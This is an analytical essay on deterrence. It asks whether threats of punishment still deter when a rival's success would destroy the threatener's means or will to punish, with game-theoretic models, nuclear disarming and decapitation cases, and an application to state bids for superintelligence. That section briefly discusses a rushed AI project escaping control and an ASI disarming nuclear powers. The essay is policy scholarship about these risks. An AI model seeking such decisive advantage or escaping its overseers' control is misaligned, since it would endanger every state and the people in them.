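# Threats against outcomes that destroy the threatener's means to punish

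## What a threat of punishment needs in order to deter

Deterrence means keeping an adversary from doing something by persuading it that it will be better off if it refrains. Governments rely on deterrence to prevent invasions and nuclear attacks, and criminal law relies on it too. Much of it consists of threats to punish, which require the punisher to still be able and willing to act after the other side has gone ahead. This can usually be taken for granted. A judge can still sentence a burglar after a successful burglary, for example. But some acts, if they succeed, cripple the party that threatened to respond. The clearest example is a nuclear strike that destroys all of a rival's missiles. A state that obtained AI far beyond human ability might be able to cripple its rivals in a similar way.

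### Denial and punishment

According to *Deterrence Theory for the Coming Decade*, an adversary may hold back because it expects to fail or because it expects to suffer too much harm even if it succeeds. The American political scientist Glenn Snyder based his distinction between deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment on these two reasons. Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it likely to fail, while deterrence by punishment threatens harm that would leave the actor worse off even if the act succeeded. Snyder introduced the distinction in a 1959 research monograph and analyzed it at greater length in his 1961 book. Torsvoll (2017), in a review that shares the book's title, *Deterrence and Defense*, credits him with being the first to make it.

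Car theft can illustrate both deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment. Swan's *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity* illustrates denial with an owner who installs cameras and anti-theft devices, or leaves nothing valuable inside, so that the thief looks for an easier car. A prison sentence, the sort of threat the Council on Foreign Relations cites from criminal justice, doesn't make the car harder to steal, but it may make the thief regret stealing it.

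Torsvoll's military example of denial is a country that positions its conventional forces to make its territory hard to conquer. His example of punishment is the nuclear arsenal, with its threat of unacceptable damage in reply. A state may be able to stop an invading army at the border but unable to hurt the invader at home, or able to destroy the invader's cities but unable to stop its army. NATO's ground forces in Europe during the Cold War were far weaker than the Soviet Union's, and the alliance relied on the American nuclear threat to compensate, as the Japanese colonel Aihito Yamashita recounts in *Glenn Snyder’s Deterrence Theory and NATO’s Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*.

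Snyder recognised that the distinction between denial and punishment is not perfectly sharp. As the economist Thomas Schelling points out about forcible defence in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, soldiers who fight a losing battle may inflict such losses that the invader would rather not have the conquest. Most cases can still be sorted by supposing that the aggressor gets everything it set out to get. Denial has then failed, but punishment may yet serve its purpose of making success not worth having. So a threat of punishment, unlike a defence, has to hold good after the rival has won.

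### Capacity and will

To deter, a threat must be credible, meaning that its target believes the threatener has both the capacity and the will to carry it out. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute essay about a plan to deter AI projects by threatening to sabotage them, also divides credibility into capacity and will.

The capacity to punish includes a state's forces, the leaders and communications that can order them into action, the money and trade the state can withhold, and the allies who would join in. For military capacity, The American Interest's *The Case for Deterrence by Denial* (2015) requires the attacker to know that the weapons can reach it and get past its defences.

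The number of bombs a country has can overstate its capacity to punish, because a bomb counts only if it still exists, and somebody can still launch it, when the time comes to retaliate. In 1959, a theory of "minimum deterrence" was gaining ground in the United States. Its supporters held that a Soviet lead in bombs hardly mattered so long as the United States could destroy Soviet cities. If 500 hydrogen bombs could devastate the Soviet Union, they saw little reason to worry that the Soviets might have 5,000. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959) dismissed this as a facile way to save money. The theory depended on the 500 bombs still being usable when they were needed.

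Will is the threatener's readiness to punish when the moment comes, given the harm that punishing would then do to the threatener. Schelling illustrates it with a character from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, a chemist who makes explosives for anarchists. The London police know who he is but leave him alone because he carries nitroglycerin in his jacket and keeps his hand on the detonator. When a companion wonders why the police would believe that he would blow himself up, the chemist replies that the means alone give him no protection, and that he is safe because of the police's impression of his character.

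The target can also believe in a capability that the threatener lacks. In 1959 the Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev warned the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to hold its position in Berlin, Soviet rockets would "fly automatically". Schelling remarks that Khrushchev may not have had any rockets capable of carrying out the threat at the time.

A threatener's will to punish depends on what is at stake. Schelling observes that nobody doubts American troops would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that they would defend France. Europeans grew more doubtful that Washington would punish a Soviet invasion of Europe once the Soviet Union could hit the American mainland with nuclear weapons. The United States still had its own nuclear weapons, but carrying out the punishment would have put American cities at risk. According to Military Strategy Magazine,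 the more recent Western effort to deter Russian aggression was limited in a similar way because what was at stake did not justify the risk of a ruinous war.

Yamashita reproduces an inequality, which he credits to the political scientist Alexander George, that puts the aggressor's reckoning into symbols. It is only a rough model, but a useful one. Deterrence is likely to succeed when the aggressor believes that

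p(C + R) > (1 − p)B

where p is the probability that the defender retaliates, C is the cost to the aggressor, R is the damage the aggressor expects to suffer, and B is the benefit of the attack. Suppose the benefit is worth 100, and the cost and damage together come to 300. Then a probability of retaliation just above one in four is enough.

The right-hand side counts the benefit only if no retaliation comes, which fits a response that also takes the prize away. If the punishment leaves the aggressor in possession, the aggressor keeps the benefit either way, and the condition becomes p(C + R) > B. With the same numbers, the probability must now exceed one in three. Punishment that does not undo the gain must therefore be more likely or harsher to deter equally well. In both versions p multiplies everything on the left, so an enormous penalty that the aggressor has no chance of suffering has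 no deterrent effect. Yamashita rates p as generally lower for punishment than for denial, since a state will hesitate before a response so destructive that it invites the same in return.

### Deterrence and compellence

Threats can also be used to make a rival stop or undo something, rather than to deter it from starting. Schelling called this use of threats or force "compellence."

He explains the difference with cars. A driver who parks across a road has made a deterrent threat, and the next driver decides whether there will be a crash. If the next driver wants the parked car moved, he has a harder job. He must drive at it so fast that he can no longer stop, but early enough for the other driver to start the engine and move.

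A state that wants to deter can put its threat in place and wait, indefinitely if the threat works. To compel, it usually has to act first and set a deadline. Often it must keep up the punishment until the rival gives way, so it needs a punishment it can endure for that long. It must also decide how much the rival has to give back, and give the rival some assurance that the pressure will end once it complies.

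What a state can do once deterrence has failed depends on the kind of aggression. If an aggressor's gains accumulate slowly, resistance along the way may still change its mind. If it is occupying an island, the other side can try to make it leave, though compellence is difficult. But Schelling points out that some acts are "once-for-all" and impossible to withdraw, and the other side has no second chance to influence those.

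### The trigger

The trigger is the event that a threatener intends to respond to by carrying out its threat. MIRI calls it a "red line" and says that the rival should not be able to do the unwanted thing without crossing the line, the deterrer should be able to detect a crossing, and both should know where the line is.

The trigger for punishment can come early or late. A state that wants to keep its rival from conquering a neighbour might threaten to respond during preparation, when the rival masses troops at the border, or during the attempt, when the troops cross. It might instead threaten punishment after success, meaning punishment triggered by the rival achieving its aim, in this case the fall of the neighbour.

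One crisis can contain more than one trigger. In October 1962, President Kennedy put pressure on the Soviet Union's preparations in Cuba by sending the fleet to stop Soviet ships on their way to the island, where the Soviets had missiles. This left Moscow about two days to decide whether its steamers should seek a collision. In his address of October 22, Kennedy also made an attack itself a trigger, declaring that the United States would answer any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against the Western Hemisphere with full retaliation against the Soviet Union.

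The trigger also doesn't determine what kind of response will follow. In MIRI's example, the United States keeps its policy on Taiwan deliberately ambiguous, but the implied red line is the start of a large-scale Chinese attack. American forces might then intervene and help defeat the invasion, which would be denial. The threat also includes severe economic consequences, which would punish China even if the invasion succeeded.

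A threatener who acts early is still at full strength but may have poor evidence, since massed troops are sometimes only on exercise. Waiting until the rival has succeeded removes that uncertainty, and in many cases the threatener is still just as able to respond.

Economic sanctions for aggression, MIRI's example of punishment, show why. If a distant trading power promises to sanction a state for conquering a small neighbour, the conquest would leave the trading power's banks, markets and export licences intact. It could impose the sanctions a week or a year after the neighbour's capital fell, and the conqueror could work this out before invading. The sanctions may be too light, or the trading power may lose interest, but the victory itself would not prevent them.

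Schelling describes a real episode with much the same structure. In June 1945 French forces under Charles de Gaulle had occupied the Aosta Valley in northern Italy against Allied plans and intended to annex it. They announced that they would treat any attempt to dislodge them as a hostile act. Instead of trying to dislodge them, President Truman notified de Gaulle that the French army would receive no more American supplies until it withdrew. Since the French depended completely on those supplies, the message "brought results". Strictly speaking, this was compellence, not deterrence, and the episode is not evidence that an advance threat would have kept the French out. It does show that seizing territory need not protect the occupier from punishment, since holding the valley gave France no control over American supplies.

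A state may threaten to destroy its rival's cities if the rival attacks its missiles, but the rival can prevent this punishment if it can destroy every missile in a single blow. The state may have been sincere and able to carry out the threat until the attack, but afterward it no longer has the means. A rival confident of this result has little to fear from the threat, however terrible the punishment would be. The argument that a successful attack can cancel a threat begins from this kind of case. The rival's confidence matters because a few surviving missiles could be enough to make the attack a disaster.

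### Why a state might want to deter a superintelligence bid

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks. A superintelligence bid is an attempt by a state or a company to obtain it before its rivals and without their consent.

Such a bid is alarming because it could produce a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder can achieve its aims against any opposition. MIRI mentions a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal as one possible form. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses the term "strategic monopoly" for a position that upends the nuclear balance and leaves rivals subject to the holder's will. It contrasts this with "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can subdue its adversaries in other ways but their nuclear deterrent still works. Subnuclear dominance would not be a decisive strategic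 advantage in the full sense, since a nuclear-armed rival could still punish the dominant state.

Hendrycks and colleagues give two reasons why other states would want to stop a bid for superintelligence, and the first is that the bid might succeed. In their view, superintelligence would speed up all later military innovation. A country that alone possessed it might be as overwhelming to the rest as the conquistadors were to the Aztecs, and its rivals would then survive on terms it set.

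They also fear that a state in a hurry could lose control of its system, which would endanger every other state, including those that took no part in the race. Punishment after the event seems pointless here for a different reason. Even if other states kept all their weapons, retaliating against the builder would not bring the system under control, and the builder would probably already be among its victims. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore focus on threats to sabotage a project before it is finished.

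## The argument that success can cancel the threat against it

The argument that a rival's success can cancel the threat to punish it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The threatener will punish only after the rival has achieved its aim.
2. The rival's success would reduce the threatener's capacity to punish, its will to punish, or both.
3. The rival foresees this when it decides whether to try.
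4. So the threat adds little to what the rival expects the attempt to cost.

The threatener need not be bluffing when it makes the threat. A rival that ignores the threat may still hold back because the attempt is expensive or likely to fail, or because it doesn't want the prize enough. The argument also doesn't apply to punishments that the threatener could still carry out after the rival succeeds, such as sanctions by a distant trading power.

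The American political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), imagines a case at the other extreme. Two gunslingers would each most like to kill the other by stealth, with no risk of retaliation, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. People who deal with each other repeatedly can often keep a bargain by answering every betrayal with another. Fearon points out that this doesn't work for the gunslingers, however long they expect to be neighbours, because the first betrayal may kill the person who would have retaliated.

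### Solving the game backwards

Game theorists have a standard way of testing threats that comes from the German economist Reinhard Selten. It starts from the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only its own. Suppose the threatener's strategy is to punish success and the rival's is not to try. If the rival believes the threat, holding back is its best choice. The threatener then never has to punish anyone, so it loses nothing by keeping its strategy. The two strategies are therefore a Nash equilibrium, even if carrying out the threat would ruin the threatener.

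To exclude equilibria of this sort, Selten proposed a stricter test in 1965, which he later named subgame perfection. A subgame is the rest of a game from some point onward. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, the players' strategies must form an equilibrium in every subgame, including those the players never reach. In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975), Selten described the purpose as ruling out "disequilibrium behavior" in those unreached parts. In the *Award ceremony speech* for the 1994 economics prize, which Selten shared, Mäler explained that threats are often empty because the player would have no interest in carrying them out if the time came.

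In one of Selten's examples, a chain of shops threatens a price war against any competitor that opens near one of its branches. In Econlib's account, the competitor can see that the chain would lose money in every town where it fought, and that its total losses would exceed what the fight was worth. So the competitor opens its shop, and the chain tolerates it.

The same reasoning applies to a threat to punish a rival's success. The threatener first announces the threat. The rival then decides whether to try, and if it tries, it succeeds or fails. If it succeeds, the threatener decides whether to punish.

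Solving the game starts with the last decision, which the threatener makes after the rival has won. If the threatener has no means of punishing left, it must accept the result. If it still has some, it compares what it would gain by hurting the winner with the harm the winner would do in return, and it may well accept the result anyway. The rival can predict this choice when it decides whether to try. If it expects the threatener to accept the result, it weighs the prize against what it would give up by trying and the chance of failure, and ignores punishment. The announcement, which comes before both decisions, makes no difference.

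Losing the will to punish and losing the capacity both prevent punishment, but for different reasons. A threatener that has lost only its will could still punish, so to predict that it won't, the rival has to assume that it will act in its own interest after a defeat, when its leaders may be furious. If the capacity is gone, the rival doesn't have to assume anything about the threatener's psychology, because even a vengeful government cannot launch missiles it no longer has. For the same reason, a device that binds a threatener to retaliate can make up for a lack of will only if the threatener still has missiles.

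A threatener might also punish for the sake of its reputation. Econlib allows that one price war could be worthwhile for the chain if it frightened competitors away from all its other branches. According to Fearon, some people explain the American interventions in Korea and Vietnam this way, and a small state or group, such as Finland or the Chechens, may fight a losing war to show that it is hard to subjugate. But a reputation is useful only to someone who expects to make more threats later. A state that expects to lose its independence for good has much less reason to fight for one.

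### A small model

A simple model can illustrate how much of the threatener's capacity has to survive, though its numbers do not describe any real case.

Suppose a rival's bid succeeds with probability p, is worth V if it succeeds, and costs c whether it succeeds or not. (In George's inequality p was the chance of retaliation, but here it is the rival's chance of success.) Punishment at full strength would cost the rival D. After the rival's success a share s of the threatener's capacity survives, and punishment follows with probability r. The rival keeps its prize even if the threatener punishes it. If the rival cares only about the average outcome, the threat deters it when

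p(V − rsD) − c ≤ 0.

Let p = 0.5, V = 100, c = 10 and D = 300. With no threat, the bid is worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 to the rival. rs must reach about 0.27 to bring that down to zero.

| Share surviving (s) | Probability of punishment (r) | Expected punishment after success (rsD) | Value of the bid to the rival | Deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 270 | −95 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 27 | 26.5 | No |
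| 0.25 | 1 | 75 | 2.5 | No |

In the top row, the rival's success leaves the threatener's capacity intact, and the threat works by a wide margin. In the middle row, the threatener is just as likely to punish but has only a tenth of its capacity left, so the rival's bid is worth making. In the bottom row, punishment is certain, but the threat still fails because a quarter of the original capacity can't do enough damage to outweigh the prize, however resolute the threatener is.

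Rearranging the condition gives rs ≥ (V − c/p)/D, so the required rs rises as the rival becomes more confident. At p = 0.1, the bid would only break even without a threat. The required rs is about 0.17 at p = 0.2 and about 0.30 at p = 0.9. The threatener therefore needs to keep more of its strength to deter the rivals most likely to win.

A common formula for deterrence, given in the encyclopedia article *Deterrence theory*, compares the probability of punishment times the harm it would do with the probability of success times its benefit. The formula treats the two probabilities as separate quantities. But if the threatener punishes only success, the rival can be punished only when it also has the prize, and if its bid fails it loses only c.

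Punishment can instead follow failure, as in a formula for nuclear first strikes in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025). The attacker escapes retaliation if it destroys the other side's arsenal and suffers D if it doesn't. With the same prize, cost and D as above, the strike is worthwhile only if its chance of success is higher than about 78 percent. D is a strong deterrent here, but only because the strike may fail. An attacker that was 95 percent sure of success would expect to gain 70.

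### Why the will to punish may fall with the capacity

The table treats r and s as separate numbers, but in practice r may fall when s falls. A success that weakens the threatener often strengthens the winner, who can then hit back harder, so the threatener must expect to suffer more for punishing while doing less damage.

Suppose that r is 0.9 when all the threatener's capacity survives, and that r falls in proportion to s. A threatener that keeps half its capacity then punishes with probability 0.45, so rs is about 0.23 and the bid is still worth 6.25 to the rival. To deter the bid, the threatener must keep about 54 percent of its capacity, compared with about 30 percent if r stays at 0.9.

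In Fearon's model, a state can lose the will to fight while keeping some ability to fight. One state grows stronger and makes demands, which the other can accept or answer with war. The stronger state demands the most that the weaker one will accept without fighting. In a simplified, one-round version, suppose the weaker state would win a war with probability 0.2, and the harm it suffered from fighting would equal the loss of a tenth of the disputed territory. War is then worth a tenth of the territory to it, so the stronger state can take the other nine-tenths and the weaker state gains nothing by fighting.

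A winner can therefore influence r. If it leaves the loser a tolerable life, the loser has something to protect and a reason to do nothing. If it takes everything, or the loser expects it to, the loser may decide that it has nothing more to fear from the winner's reply, and r could rise even as s falls. A winner that planned to keep the loser quiet would have to convince the loser of its moderation, which may be difficult just after a surprise attack.

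### How far the premises hold

Success may destroy a smaller share of the threatener's capacity to punish than of its weapons. Suppose an attack leaves a state with 50 of its 1,000 warheads. If the state aimed that remaining 5 percent at the largest cities, it might do 40 percent of the harm that the whole arsenal could have done. In the model, s should then be 0.4, and with r at 0.9 the threat would deter. The state's allies may also have weapons that the attack did not hit.

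Even an artificial superintelligence (ASI) might have trouble completely disarming a nuclear power. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney considers ways it might try, such as using miniature drones to block missile launchers. He thinks dozens of warheads could remain, partly because states can keep their nuclear command systems physically cut off from outside networks.

Tan takes nearly the opposite view of a race to build artificial general intelligence, a system able to do every cognitive task a person can do. He writes that there is "no credible threat of a second strike" in such a race. He assumes that the state that comes second keeps almost none of the value, because the first would dominate it militarily and in every other domain. This amounts to setting s near zero in the model above, and Tan doesn't use his equations to test the assumption.

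Tan also derives that the size of the potential disaster in his race has no effect on the point at which competition pushes the players to deploy their systems. The disaster comes from a misaligned AI and would hurt the winner and the loser equally, so it cancels out when a competitor compares the two positions. This result does not apply to a punishment that falls on the winner alone, because the loser would not share that loss. One of Tan's proposed remedies is legal liability for whoever deploys an unsafe system.

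The argument also depends on what the rival believes. Suppose half of the threatener's capacity would survive but the rival thinks only a fifth would, and r is 0.9. The rival values the bid at 13 and goes ahead, but the bid's true value is −27.5, so a well-informed rival would have been deterred. A rival's overestimate of the surviving capacity can protect a threatener whose threat is empty, as it would have protected Khrushchev if the West had believed in rockets he didn't have.

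Governments have misjudged each other's strength by wide margins. Fearon recounts that before the war of 1904, Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side even odds if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence on the forces in the region, but it could not just tell the Russians how strong it was. They would have had no reason to believe it, and explaining its plans might have spoiled them. A state that wants to show that its missiles would survive an attack has a similar difficulty, because the most convincing evidence might be their location, which is also what an attacker would most like to know.

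Even a rival that expects to destroy nearly everything may not want to take the risk. If rs is only 0.01, the threat in the model still works when D is at least 8,000, or eighty times the value of the prize. That ratio is conceivable if the prize is a border province and the punishment is the loss of several cities. It is harder to believe if the prize is lasting dominance over every other state, since few punishments would be eighty times as bad as that prize is good.

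The rival should also consider more than the average share of capacity that would survive. An attack that is sure to leave the victim a tenth of its capacity has the same average as one with a 90 percent chance of leaving nothing and a 10 percent chance of destroying nothing. But if the victim's will falls in proportion to its capacity, as supposed above, a victim that has lost nothing is far more likely to strike back than one left with a tenth. With D at 300, the expected punishment is therefore 2.7 for the first attack and 27 for the second, and neither is enough to deter. Raising D to 3,000 would deter the second attack but not the first.

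A small chance of punishment can also come from error or rage. Selten later allowed for a small probability that a player makes a mistake, known as a "trembling hand". If a rival puts the chance of an irrational or accidental retaliation at one in a hundred, and the threatener's weapons would all survive, rs is again 0.01. If none of the weapons would survive, rs is zero, because the threatener could not retaliate even by mistake or in anger.

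Tan accepts that nobody could enforce liability after an existential disaster, but he expects it to deter developers anyway, because they cannot know before deploying a system how bad a failure would be. This seems only partly right. Developers have reason to fear liability for disasters that the courts would survive. The possibility of a disaster that destroyed the courts might frighten them for other reasons, but it gives them no more reason to fear a lawsuit.

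### Threats that are suicidal from the start

A threat may also lack credibility because carrying it out would be suicidal, even though the threatener's weapons work. The American analyst Daniel Ellsberg discussed this problem in a 1959 lecture, later printed as *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968). In it, a victim chooses whether to resist or comply, and a threatener chooses whether to accept or punish. Ellsberg thought threats were inherently implausible because carrying them out would usually harm the threatener or be irrational.

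A state might threaten to destroy its rival's cities if the rival, which has a large nuclear arsenal, seizes a small island. If the rival takes the island, the state still has all its missiles, so s is 1. But firing them would lead the rival to destroy the state's own cities, so r is close to zero. The rival's success doesn't cause this, because the threat was just as hard to believe before the landing.

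Moving the trigger earlier helps tell the two problems apart. If the state threatened to destroy the rival's cities as soon as the landing craft set out, it would still be threatening suicide over an island. But if the rival were preparing to destroy the state's missiles, timing would matter a great deal, because the state would have the means to respond before the attack and might not have them afterwards.

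The threat made by Conrad's chemist, who kept his hand on the detonator, could have failed in two ways. The police might have doubted that he would blow himself up, a doubt his reputation was meant to settle. Or an officer might have pinned his hand before he could squeeze, in which case the arrest itself would have removed the danger, however willing he was to die.

The two problems can occur together. A rival's victory may leave the threatener's weapons intact but make using them suicidal, because the rival now has better defences or more weapons of its own. This counts as a loss of will in the argument, since the threatener would have been willing to punish the rival if the victory had not made doing so more dangerous.

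### The commitment problem behind preventive war

The other neighbouring problem is about promises of restraint. A rising state may offer to behave moderately once it is strong, so that its rivals will leave it alone now. Its rivals have little reason to believe the offer, because nobody will be able to hold it to its word. Fearon calls this a commitment problem and uses it to explain preventive war, in which a declining state attacks a rising one before the balance of power shifts.

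In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. German leaders before 1914 worried about what Russia would do in the Balkans as its military power grew. Russia might have wished to promise not to push hard enough to endanger Austria-Hungary, but Fearon thinks such a deal would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing. Once Russia was stronger, it would have been tempted to pursue a more aggressive policy, and Austria-Hungary would have had to accept it. Fearon claims only that this made German leaders more willing to risk war, not that it caused the war by itself.

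Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that the danger of war comes from shifts in power that are both large and fast. In one version of his model, two states dispute a territory. Let q be the drop in the declining state's chance of winning a war and f the fraction of the territory's value that fighting would destroy. If the declining state is patient enough, it fights now when q(1 − f) > f. Suppose its chance of winning is about to fall by 0.3. If war would destroy a tenth of the value, q(1 − f) is 0.27, which is more than 0.1, so the state attacks. If war would destroy three-tenths, q(1 − f) is 0.21, which is less than 0.3, so this condition for war no longer holds. The rising state can offer concessions today, but Powell calls a promise to accept less tomorrow than it could get by fighting "inherently incredible".

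In the preventive-war problem, the rising state cannot commit itself to restraint after it has won, while in cases where success cancels a threat, the weaker state cannot commit itself to punishment after it has lost. The two problems may have different solutions. Fearon notes that a rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving up some of the sources of its new strength, and that great powers once compensated each other with territory for this reason. Such a concession could make a promise of restraint more believable, but it would help a threat of punishment only if it left the other side with more power to punish.

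The two problems are nevertheless connected, as Fearon recognises. If the declining state could commit itself to fighting later, the rising state would gain no bargaining power as it grew, and the declining state would have no need to attack preventively. In his model it can't commit itself, because when the time comes it will prefer to give in. Attacking now is attractive partly because the declining state can't threaten punishment later. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning to the period before one state develops superintelligence, and finds a significant risk that another will attack first.

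## Losing the capacity to punish: decapitation and disarming strikes

An attacker can take away a state's capacity to punish in two ways, and attackers often combine them. A disarming strike attacks the weapons with which the victim could retaliate, such as missiles in silos and bombers on runways, and aims to leave the victim's leaders with nothing to fire. A decapitation strike attacks the leaders and their command system to prevent an organised response. If the strike fully succeeds, nobody is left to order the use of the surviving weapons, or the order never reaches the crews.

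### Counting the weapons that would be left

A second strike is retaliation with the forces that survive an enemy's first strike. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that a state can deter an attack only if it could still strike back afterward. He wrote the paper in 1958 and published it in Foreign Affairs in 1959. He was responding to the view, held by many people at the time, that a surprise attack would be irrational as long as both sides had hydrogen bombs.

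The journalist Richard Rovere had written that a Russian attack would be folly even if the Russians had 10,000 warheads, with a missile for each, and the Americans had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter pointed out that this assumed the ten bombs would be delivered. He put a bomber's chance of surviving at about one in a million, even if the bombers stood at ten separate places in very strong shelters.

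Wohlstetter thought a retaliatory force had to meet six requirements, and surviving the attack was only one of them. The force had to operate in peacetime at a bearable cost and without too many accidents or false alarms. After it survived an attack, somebody had to decide to retaliate and get the order to the crews. The weapons then had to reach enemy territory, get past its defences, and destroy targets that the enemy might have sheltered or evacuated. Wohlstetter calculated that five half-megaton weapons might destroy half the population of an unsheltered city of 900,000, but that good blast shelters would raise the number needed to about 60.

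A weapon has to complete every step to destroy its target, so disrupting any one step can make most of the force useless. Suppose, for illustration, that each weapon has an 80 percent chance of completing each of five steps: surviving the attack, receiving its order, reaching enemy territory, getting past the defences and destroying its target. About 33 percent of the weapons then succeed. Now suppose the enemy leaves the surviving weapons alone and attacks headquarters and radio stations instead, cutting the chance of receiving the order to 10 percent. Only about 4 percent then succeed. To do as much harm by attacking the weapons, the enemy would have had to destroy seven of every eight that survived.

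Buying more bombers was a poor defense against a disarming strike. Wohlstetter estimated that a squadron of heavy bombers, with its tankers and other equipment, cost perhaps $500 million over five years, and that a missile costing about $16 million could destroy it on the ground. Even after he allowed for missiles that failed or missed, the attacker had a cost advantage of ten to one or better.

He also criticised writers who took comfort from how unpredictable a nuclear war would be. An attacker can study the defender for years and choose when to strike, so it faces less uncertainty than the defender does. The Soviets knew how accurate their own missiles were, so American ignorance on this point would not deter them.

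Wohlstetter expected a vast increase in the attack the Soviet Union could deliver with little warning. Its long-range missile force grew more slowly than many Americans feared, and satellite photographs in 1961 showed only a handful of launchers. The smaller force meant less of a threat in those years, but it didn't make unprotected American bombers any harder to destroy.

### Command as the easier target

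By the early 1980s both superpowers had missile submarines and hardened silos, and neither could expect to destroy all the other's weapons. The American political scientist John Steinbruner argued that command was the weak point. In *Nuclear Decapitation*, an article in the winter 1981–82 issue of Foreign Policy, he estimated that fewer than 100 of the Soviet Union's thousands of warheads, if well aimed, could damage American command centres and communications badly enough that nobody could control or coordinate the people in charge of individual weapons. He thought even 50 would probably leave the country unable to use its strategic forces for any coherent purpose.

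Steinbruner accepted that after an attack with 50 warheads, some American bomber crews, submarine officers and missile crews might still retaliate on their own and do terrible damage. But the United States would lose the ability to choose targets, hold weapons in reserve or stop. A Soviet leader who cared only about whether Moscow would survive could take little comfort from his estimate. The estimate was more worrying for American plans to fight a limited nuclear war, which depended on that control.

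A decapitation strike also carries a different kind of risk from a disarming strike. An attacker that fires at a thousand silos can expect some missiles to survive and can roughly estimate how many. An attack on the command system is closer to all or nothing, because nearly the whole arsenal may still be usable if one officer with the right authority and a working radio survives. As in the earlier model, a small chance of full retaliation may then deter an attacker better than a weak reply that is certain to come.

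Leaders who expect an attack to kill them or cut them off within minutes have a reason to fire on the first warning, which may be false. Steinbruner (1986), in *Managerial Demands of Modern Weapons Systems*, examined the burdens that modern forces place on the people who must make such decisions. According to Hermann, specialists generally accepted that a crisis would be less dangerous if both superpowers trusted their command systems, as well as their weapons, to survive an attack. The American defence budgets for 1985 to 1989 included a major programme to improve command and communications.

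### Arrangements for retaliating after the blow

The simplest ways to protect weapons are to spread them out, keep them moving or hide them. Dispersal forces the enemy to attack more places, though each new base costs the defender much more than one extra missile costs the attacker. Keeping bombers in the air protects them from attacks on their bases, but it is expensive and can be dangerous. American B-52s carrying hydrogen bombs crashed at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and near Thule in Greenland in 1968, and both accidents scattered plutonium.

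Submarines are better at surviving an attack because the attacker doesn't know where they are. The United States sent its first Polaris missile submarine on patrol in 1960, and Britain has kept at least one missile submarine at sea since 1969. The patrols are public knowledge, but the boats' positions are secret. Their weakness, which Wohlstetter saw before the first patrol, is communication. Submarines are hard to reach by radio, and the enemy can jam the signals or destroy the transmitters. If a navy wants a boat to be able to retaliate without receiving orders, it has to give the crew more control, which makes an unauthorised launch easier. Wohlstetter warned more generally that decentralised control raised the risk of accidents.

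President Eisenhower prepared for a loss of communications by delegating in advance the authority to use nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) dates his approval of the instructions to late 1959. The instructions applied when commanders had no time or no means to contact higher authorities. For example, if the Soviets launched missiles at the United States and nobody could reach the president, certain commanders could use nuclear weapons in response. The Archive lists the heads of the Strategic Air Command and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic among these commanders.

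An officer with this authority might mistake a communications failure for the destruction of Washington. Eisenhower's officials tried to limit this danger in a 1957 draft that restricted commanders to necessary weapons and military targets and required them to report to the president immediately. The website The President and the Bomb reproduces the draft in *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*. Declassified documents confirm the policy but not all of its details. The Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* reported that Presidents Kennedy and Johnson seemed to have continued the instructions, and that it was unclear how many commanders had the authority.

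The Soviet Union prepared for the loss of its leaders with a system called Perimeter, which entered service in the mid-1980s. Western writers nicknamed it the Dead Hand. According to former Soviet officers, the leadership could activate Perimeter during a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and the links to the General Staff failed, a few duty officers in a deep bunker gained the authority to retaliate. They could launch rockets that would fly across the country and radio firing orders to the surviving missiles.

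In most of these accounts, people make the final decision, so the popular picture of a fully automatic doomsday machine is probably wrong. The accounts rest largely on interviews and memoirs, and their details are less certain than those of Eisenhower's instructions. The danger was that the sensors might give a false reading when communications had also failed, and junior officers with almost no information would then have to decide whether to destroy the United States.

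Britain has planned for the death of the person who would decide whether to retaliate. Each new prime minister handwrites a letter to the commander of each of the country's four missile submarines, and each submarine carries its letter in a safe. The commander opens it only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the British government. According to published descriptions, the prime minister can order the commander to retaliate, order him not to, leave the choice to him, or put the submarine under an ally's command. Officials destroy the letters unopened when the prime minister leaves office.

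These "letters of last resort" are known to exist, but their contents are secret, so an enemy can't tell whether Britain would retaliate. The submarine's crew can also fire without a code from shore, so Britain could still carry out the threat after London is destroyed. But this makes Britain rely on the crew's discipline, and on the commander to judge correctly whether silence from home means the government is gone.

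North Korea went further in public with its nuclear law of September 2022. If an attack endangers the command system of its nuclear forces, the law requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" under a plan decided in advance. The law is aimed at South Korea's stated intention to strike the North's leadership in a war. State media published the text, but outsiders don't know whether North Korean officers have the orders, codes and communications to carry it out. If they do, the risk of a mistake is serious, because a conventional strike on a headquarters might be enough to set off a nuclear one.

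Leaving aside whether it is rational for a state to bind itself like this, publishing such a law makes sense if the aim is deterrence, because an attacker can't take account of an arrangement it has never heard of. Eisenhower's instructions were secret. Soviet planners may have guessed that such instructions existed, but they could not read the terms. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret too. One explanation from some former Soviet officers is that the system was meant to calm their own leaders, because a leader who trusted it to avenge him could wait to see whether a warning was real.

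### Hezbollah in 2024

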